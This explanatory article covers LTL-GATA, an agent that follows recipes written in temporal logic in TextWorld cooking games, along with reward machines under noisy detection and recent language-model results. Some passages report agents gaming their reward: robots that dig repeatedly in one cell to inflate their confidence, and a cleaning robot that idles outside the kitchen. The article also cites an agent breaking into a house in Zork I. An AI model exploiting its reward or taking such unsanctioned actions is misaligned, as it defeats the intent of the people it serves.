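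Cook2LTL first splits each sentence into parts, such as the verb, the object, the place and the time. The researchers labelled 1,000 recipe steps by hand to train this component. If the robot can't perform an action directly, a language model breaks it down into simpler actions the robot can perform. "Refrigerate the apple", for instance, becomes four actions in sequence. The system then writes the actions as a nested formula, $\Diamond(a_1\wedge\Diamond(a_2\wedge\dots))$, and uses UNTIL for phrases with words such as "until" and "before". It also stores each breakdown for reuse, which cut calls to the language model by 51 percent and the cost by 42 percent.

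Mavrogiannis and colleagues include the order and the intermediate steps in the formula, while Tuli and colleagues leave them out. Including them suits a robot that needs a complete plan before it starts. LTL-GATA can work with a less detailed formula because it plays its training games repeatedly and can learn that chopping requires a knife. A more detailed formula also gives the translator more chances to make a mistake.

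### Detect which statements are true

The second weak point is detecting which of a formula's statements have come true, since even a perfect formula is only useful if the agent can do this. LTL-GATA uses GATA's belief graph as its event detector, so `red-potato-is-chopped` counts as true when the graph contains (red potato, is, chopped). The game's text affects progression only through the graph.

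The graph can contain only facts that its updater has learned to recognise. The original training data for GATA had no fact for reading the cookbook, so the agent could never have completed its first instruction. Tuli and colleagues added (cookbook, is, examined) to the true graphs in that data and trained the updater to produce it. Any other missing fact that an instruction depends on would have to be added the same way.

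Under the rules of progression, false facts in the graph cause longer-lasting errors in tracking the recipe than missed facts do. If the graph wrongly lists the potato as chopped for a single step, progression removes chopping from the agent's checklist, and the item stays off even after the graph is corrected. If the graph instead records the chopping two steps late, the item is just removed two steps late. For the cookbook instruction, a missed fact is more harmful. If the graph misses the reading at step 1, the agent receives a penalty and the episode ends, even though the agent followed the instruction.

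*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of error more generally. Four members of the 2022 team co-wrote it with Chen and Toro Icarte. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and specifies the reward for each change of state. In the potato game, the formulas left after each step play the same role as the machine's states.

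In Li and colleagues' main example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Some cells contain iron pyrite, which the robot can't reliably tell from gold. It estimates the chance of gold in each cell, and for one pyrite cell its estimate is 60 percent. The simplest method, which they call Naive, treats anything above 50 percent as a fact. When the robot digs in that cell, its reward machine moves to the state "has gold". Each later state builds on the previous one, so the mistake carries forward. In the experiment, the robot often dug up pyrite there and went straight to the depot.

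Keeping probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can also fail. If the robot digs in a cell with a 30 percent chance of gold, it should be 30 percent confident that it has gold. If it digs there again and treats the result as new evidence, its confidence rises to $1-0.7^2$, or 51 percent, and after $k$ attempts to $1-0.7^k$. But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so digging again doesn't change the chance that the robot has gold. Robots trained this way dug repeatedly in the same place. In another environment, a cleaning robot waited outside the kitchen until it was almost certain that the chores were already done.

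Li and colleagues propose training a model to predict the state of the reward machine directly from everything the agent has seen and done, which they call Temporal Dependency Modelling. Such a model can learn that two detections come from the same cell and shouldn't count twice. In the gold example, the researchers built this in by counting only the first dig in each cell, and the robot dug in several cells before going to the depot. Across four environments, agents using this method learned about as fast and scored about as well as agents with a perfect detector. The method also estimated the state of the task more accurately than the other two methods. An agent with a memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of the environments.

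Li and colleagues cite LTL-GATA as an example of the Naive method, but note that it deals only with facts the agent can observe. This makes the problem less serious than in the gold example, where the robot never finds out whether it has gold. A player who chops a potato can read the result, so errors in the cooking games come mainly from an updater that misreads the text, and a better updater could prevent them.

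The remedy would need changes to work with LTL-GATA. It requires the true state of the task during training, which TextWorld could provide. But its model also learns the states of one particular reward machine, and every cooking game has its own recipe. An agent would need a model that can estimate progress on recipes it has never seen. A better detector may be a simpler option. In a driving game, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge from images which statements were true. Without any special training, it did nearly as well as a detector they had trained on correct answers.

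More recent work has dropped the need for correct answers about individual events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, had agents learn the reward machine itself from unreliable sensors, knowing for certain only when an episode had ended and whether it had succeeded. One of their examples shows why even an accurate detector can mislead. A sensor for coffee machines is right 99 percent of the time, but only 2 of the 108 cells in the building have a coffee machine. By Bayes' rule, when the sensor reports one, the chance that it is really there is

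$$\frac{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}+0.01\times\frac{106}{108}}\approx 0.65.$$

A fixed confidence cut-off for sensor reports can work well or fail completely. With sensors at 80 percent confidence, a cut-off of 0.7 gave good results in a coffee delivery task, while a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every report and the agent learned nothing. Agents that kept the probabilities did well without a cut-off. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts repeated evidence twice, as Li and colleagues warned, but found that this had little effect in their experiments.

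At 80 percent confidence, Parac and colleagues' agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, somewhat worse with four, and much worse with five. The potato recipe also has five parts, but the comparison with LTL-GATA is a loose inference, because Parac and colleagues' agents had to work out the task from noisy examples and rarely saw a long task completed without a sensor error. LTL-GATA gets the task from its translator and only has to track it.

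## How to train the agent and judge the results

LTL-GATA chooses commands much as GATA does, except that its input also includes the formula it has yet to complete. Tuli and colleagues trained both agents on the same games and compared their scores. They then removed parts of LTL-GATA to see which ones are necessary.

### Score each permitted command

At each step, the game gives the agent a description and a list of permitted commands. The updater revises the belief graph, and progression uses the new graph to rewrite the formula. Separate encoders then turn the description, the formula and the graph into 64 numbers each: $o'_t$, $\varphi'_t$ and $g'_t$. The agent joins them into one list of 192 numbers,

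$$z_t=[o'_t;\varphi'_t;g'_t].$$

A fourth encoder turns each permitted command $a_i$ into another 64 numbers, $a'_i$. The action selector (AS), a small network with two layers, takes all 256 numbers and returns the reward it expects to follow that command:

$$Q_i=\mathrm{AS}([a'_i;z_t]).$$

The agent repeats this for every command, so the list can be any length, and normally picks the command with the highest estimate.

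Suppose the player holds the red potato and a knife, and the list of commands includes chopping, slicing and dicing the potato. The kitchen looks the same whichever cut the recipe requires. But the formula contains `EVENTUALLY red-potato-is-chopped`, so the network can learn to select the matching command.

The formula enters the network as ordinary text, such as "eventually pepper_is_cut". The encoder treats each basic statement, here "pepper_is_cut", as a single word. Its starting numbers are the average of those for "pepper", "is" and "cut", which come from fastText, a set of word representations that other researchers had trained on web pages. The agent therefore starts with some information about foods that never appear in its training games.

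GATA used one text encoder for both descriptions and commands, but Tuli and colleagues found that LTL-GATA did better with a separate encoder for each. They also simply joined the inputs together instead of using GATA's more elaborate method of combining them, and this worked just as well.

### Train on a few games and test on new ones

The researchers reused the games that Adhikari and colleagues had generated for GATA. Each level has training sets of 20 and 100 games, 20 validation games, and 20 test games.

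Every agent learned by Double DQN, which trains a network to estimate rewards using the double Q-learning target described earlier. Each agent played 100,000 episodes, or single plays of a game, of at most 50 steps. For the first 1,000 episodes, it chose commands at random. Over the next 3,000, the share of random commands fell to 10 percent. At level 3, the agent instead explored by picking commands at random, favouring those with higher estimates. It stored up to 500,000 past steps and learned from samples of them, with more weight on steps where its estimates had been far off.

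With 20 training games, an agent plays each game 5,000 times on average over 100,000 episodes. It could memorise which cut works in which kitchen and score well in training without reading a recipe. This may partly explain why GATA never learned to use the cookbook, although the paper doesn't test it. With 100 games, each game comes up about 1,000 times and there is more to memorise.

Tuli and colleagues trained each agent three times with different random seeds. From each run, they kept the version that did best on the validation games, let it play the test games with a limit of 100 steps, and averaged the three results. LTL-GATA and the corrected GATA each took about 24 hours to train on the small set and 48 on the large one, on a workstation with two graphics cards.

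With only 20 test games, each game counts for 5 percentage points of success rate, and the standard error for one trained agent with a true success rate of 50 percent is about 11 points. Averaging over three seeds only partly helps, because all three agents play the same 20 games. Small differences between agents may therefore be due to chance, though large ones are still informative.

### Compare the agents level by level

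The paper compares LTL-GATA with both versions of GATA and with an agent that reads only the text. It shows most of the scores as bar charts without exact values.

At level 0, the player only has to take the ingredient before preparing the meal. The older agents kept earning at least 95 percent of the points on the validation games at this level, so Tuli and colleagues stopped training them early. An agent loses little by ignoring the recipe here because it doesn't have to guess how to cut the ingredient.

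The difference is clearest at level 2. After training on 20 games, LTL-GATA scored about as well at level 2 as at level 1, while the other agents' scores fell sharply. Its success rate at level 2 was about 82 percent of its points score, averaged over both training sets, compared with about 60 percent for the corrected GATA. LTL-GATA therefore earned more points, and a larger share of them came from games it finished.

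Training on 100 games improved LTL-GATA considerably. Tuli and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of basic statements in the training games, which would help it with new recipes. That is plausible, but the larger set also contains more kitchens and is harder to memorise, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

LTL-GATA's lead was modest at level 3, which has nine rooms. In individual games, the researchers found that both agents often failed to reach the kitchen, and the formula for reaching it contains no directions. LTL-GATA handles its instructions one at a time and only has to read the cookbook after reaching the kitchen, so in many games it never got to that step. Tuli and colleagues suggest that formulas could record which rooms the agent has visited or store directions it has learned, but they did not try this.

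### Remove one part at a time

The researchers tested the effect of progression at level 1 with 100 training games. Without progression, LTL-GATA performed worse than the older agents, even though it still received a formula. They suggest that an instruction that never changes confuses the agent.

In principle, an agent with only the original formula could work out what is left by comparing the recipe with its belief graph, which records that the potato has been chopped. Progression does that comparison for it. The drop in performance without progression suggests that the network didn't learn to make the comparison itself, which would fit with GATA's failure to use a recipe stored in its graph.

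The bonus and the early ending of a game both depend on progression, but the researchers don't explain how they worked in the run without it. If they were calculated from the unchanged formula, the agent may have lost its completion bonus as well. Part of the drop could then come from the reward rather than from what the agent read.

Next, Tuli and colleagues removed the bonus and the early ending separately, at level 1 with both training sets and at level 2 with 20 games. LTL-GATA kept its advantage with either one alone, because each gives the agent a reason to open the cookbook. Without the bonus, an agent that starts with any other command still loses nearly all the points because the game ends early.

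Tuli and colleagues removed both only at level 2 with 20 training games. The agent then stopped opening the cookbook, so it never received the recipe formula, and its performance dropped to match GATA's. This run shows that the agent needs an incentive to read, but it can't show how useful the recipe formula would be without one.

The wording of the statements made little difference. The researchers replaced "pepper_is_cut" with the separate words "pepper is cut", hoping the agent would handle new recipes better after training on only 20 games. Its scores at levels 1 and 2 barely changed.

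### Find the missing comparisons

Tuli and colleagues argue that their results show the benefit of writing instructions in a formal language. Part of their evidence is that GATA did not improve when they forced it to read the cookbook. But LTL-GATA differs from that agent in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Run | Opens the cookbook | Completion bonus | Recipe tracked for the agent | Result |
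|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATA | rarely | no | no | baseline |
| GATA, forced to read | always | no | no | no better than baseline |
| LTL-GATA | yes | yes | yes | well above GATA at level 2 |
| LTL-GATA, early ending only | yes | no | yes | keeps its advantage |
| LTL-GATA, neither incentive | no | no | no recipe received | about GATA's level |
| GATA, forced to read, with bonus | always | yes | no | not reported |
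| GATA with a plain checklist | always | either | yes, without logic | not reported |

The bonus is unlikely to explain the whole difference. LTL-GATA did well without it, with the early ending alone, when it received only the game's own points. The GATA that had to read the cookbook received the same reward. But GATA might have improved with a bonus, because the extra reward for eating the meal might have been enough to make it use the recipe in its belief graph. Without a run that gives GATA the bonus, we can't tell whether its problem was how it stored the recipe or how little it gained from following it.

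The run with a plain checklist matters more for the argument about formal language. LTL-GATA gets a recipe that a hand-written program has already parsed, while GATA must extract it from the text with a learned updater. Each item also disappears from LTL-GATA's input once it is done. Either advantage could improve its scores without any logic. Every recipe formula uses only the operators "eventually" and "and", so they can't help the agent tell recipes or steps apart.

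The researchers could easily have tested this by deleting those two words from the agent's input. If the scores had stayed the same, parsing and tracking would have explained the agent's performance. As it stands, the results don't show that temporal logic is a better way to write the recipe than an ordinary list.

Tuli and colleagues also argue that the method could work beyond cooking games. The operators of temporal logic are the same in every domain, and only the basic statements are specific to cooking, so an agent for another kind of game could keep the operators and replace the statements. This is an advantage over a checklist designed for one task, but all their experiments use cooking games.

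### Constrain and monitor the agent

In their discussion of wider impact, Tuli and colleagues propose two safety uses for tracked instructions, one of which is to constrain what an agent may do based on what has happened so far. For example, a rule might forbid a robot that has touched a contaminated surface from entering a ward until the robot has been disinfected, and progression would track whether the rule currently applies. The experiments contain no such rules, so it is still unknown how well LTL-GATA would obey a prohibition that lasts the whole game.

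People can also read the remaining formula to see where an agent is stuck. This works best for steps the agent has not done yet, because the formula doesn't show when cutting an ingredient the wrong way has made a step impossible. The formula also depends on the agent's belief graph, so an error in the graph misleads both the agent and the person watching it.

The researchers acknowledge that following instructions can do harm, especially when the instructions are incomplete, mistaken or immoral. Their example is the agent mentioned earlier that breaks into a house in Zork I. A formula such as `ALWAYS NOT house-is-broken-into` could in principle rule this out, but someone would have to think of the prohibition beforehand, and the event detector would have to recognise a break-in. Much of the difficulty is that people leave many prohibitions unstated because they consider them obvious.

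LTL-GATA's bonus makes bad instructions more of a concern because it rewards the agent for completing whatever formula the translator produces, even if it doesn't reflect what the user meant. Tuli and colleagues mention health care, where the wrong treatment can be fatal, and leave these dangers to later work.

### Compare with today's language models

The best language models now earn all or nearly all the points in TextWorld's cooking games without training on the individual games. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 122 text games, including ten cooking games of increasing difficulty. The easiest takes seven moves in one room, and the hardest takes 44 moves, with three ingredients and 12 rooms. They prompted each model to finish with the highest score and type one short command at a time, without giving it advice about cooking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 95.5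 percent of the points, and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 100 percent in a single run. Smaller models did much worse, with Llama 3.1 8B averaging 29.7 percent.

The study also includes a direct test of instruction following, based on the children's game Simon Says. In the harder version, the model receives a list of commands at the start and must carry them out in order. Each correct command earns a point, and a mistake restarts the game. The model is told what to do but must keep track of its place in the list, which progression does for LTL-GATA. Many models did poorly, and Cui and colleagues analysed transcripts only for those that scored at least 90 percent on a version with 100 steps.

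Scores on Simon Says correlated strongly with scores on the other games ($r=0.83$). The other games may also require the ability to follow a long list, as Cui and colleagues suggest. But the models also differ greatly in size and general ability, and those differences alone could explain the correlation.

Games written for people remained far harder in these tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned just under 10 percent of the points on 54 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 13.4 percent. On the later leaderboard of Microsoft's *tale suite*, OpenAI's o3 earned 100 percent on the cooking games at its medium setting and 16.1 percent on the human-written games at its high setting. The 100-step limit explains part of this, since even a perfect walkthrough would earn only 57 percent within it. The models still scored far below that, even though Cui and colleagues strongly suspect some had seen transcripts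 of Zork I in training.

Some models still have trouble navigating. In *Beyond Manuals and Tasks*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 25 cooking games with up to 12 rooms and counted only finished games as successes. With no limit on steps, GPT-4.1 won 93 percent and DeepSeek-V3 only 37 percent, largely because DeepSeek-V3 kept making navigation errors. The researchers then had a separate program explore each game in advance and write a fact sheet that included where things were. With this sheet, the success rates rose to 100 and 95 percent. LTL-GATA had a similar weakness at level 3, and for DeepSeek-V3, written notes without any temporal logic largely removed the problem. But the notes mostly describe the game's world, so a plain checklist remains untested.

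Results from 2026 show that these games are still difficult for small models. In *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-Step LLM Interaction* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B won 55 percent of cooking games, but only 2 percent after the researchers compressed it to 3 bits per parameter to save time and memory. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports results for ten games at each of three difficulties. Jev won all ten easy games and five medium ones, while Qwen3.8-27B won two easy games and three medium ones. Neither model won any of the hard games, which had three ingredients and nine rooms.

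The 2026 evidence on human-written games is mixed. The blog post *Low Impact Fruit* discusses results from *Playing With AI* (2026), in which language models averaged about 50 of the 350 points in Zork. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room adventure with a difficult central puzzle, built to test new models. An agent using Claude Opus 5 was the first to solve it. This is only one game, but its author wrote it from scratch, so the model is less likely to have known the solution beforehand.

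These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2022. LTL-GATA is a small network that learned to play from its training games, with only word representations and a belief-graph updater trained beforehand. A large language model has already learned from its training text that chopping requires a knife. Its input can also include the whole game so far, so it doesn't need a belief graph to keep track of the cookbook's recipe.

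The tasks differ too. LTL-GATA picked from a short list of permitted commands and followed recipes with one ingredient, while the models in TALES had to type their own commands and follow recipes with up to three. But a wrong cut ended the game for LTL-GATA, whereas TALES restarts a failed game and lets the model try again within the 100-step limit. TALES also reports points rather than finished games, so a score of 95.5 percent doesn't show how many meals the model completed.
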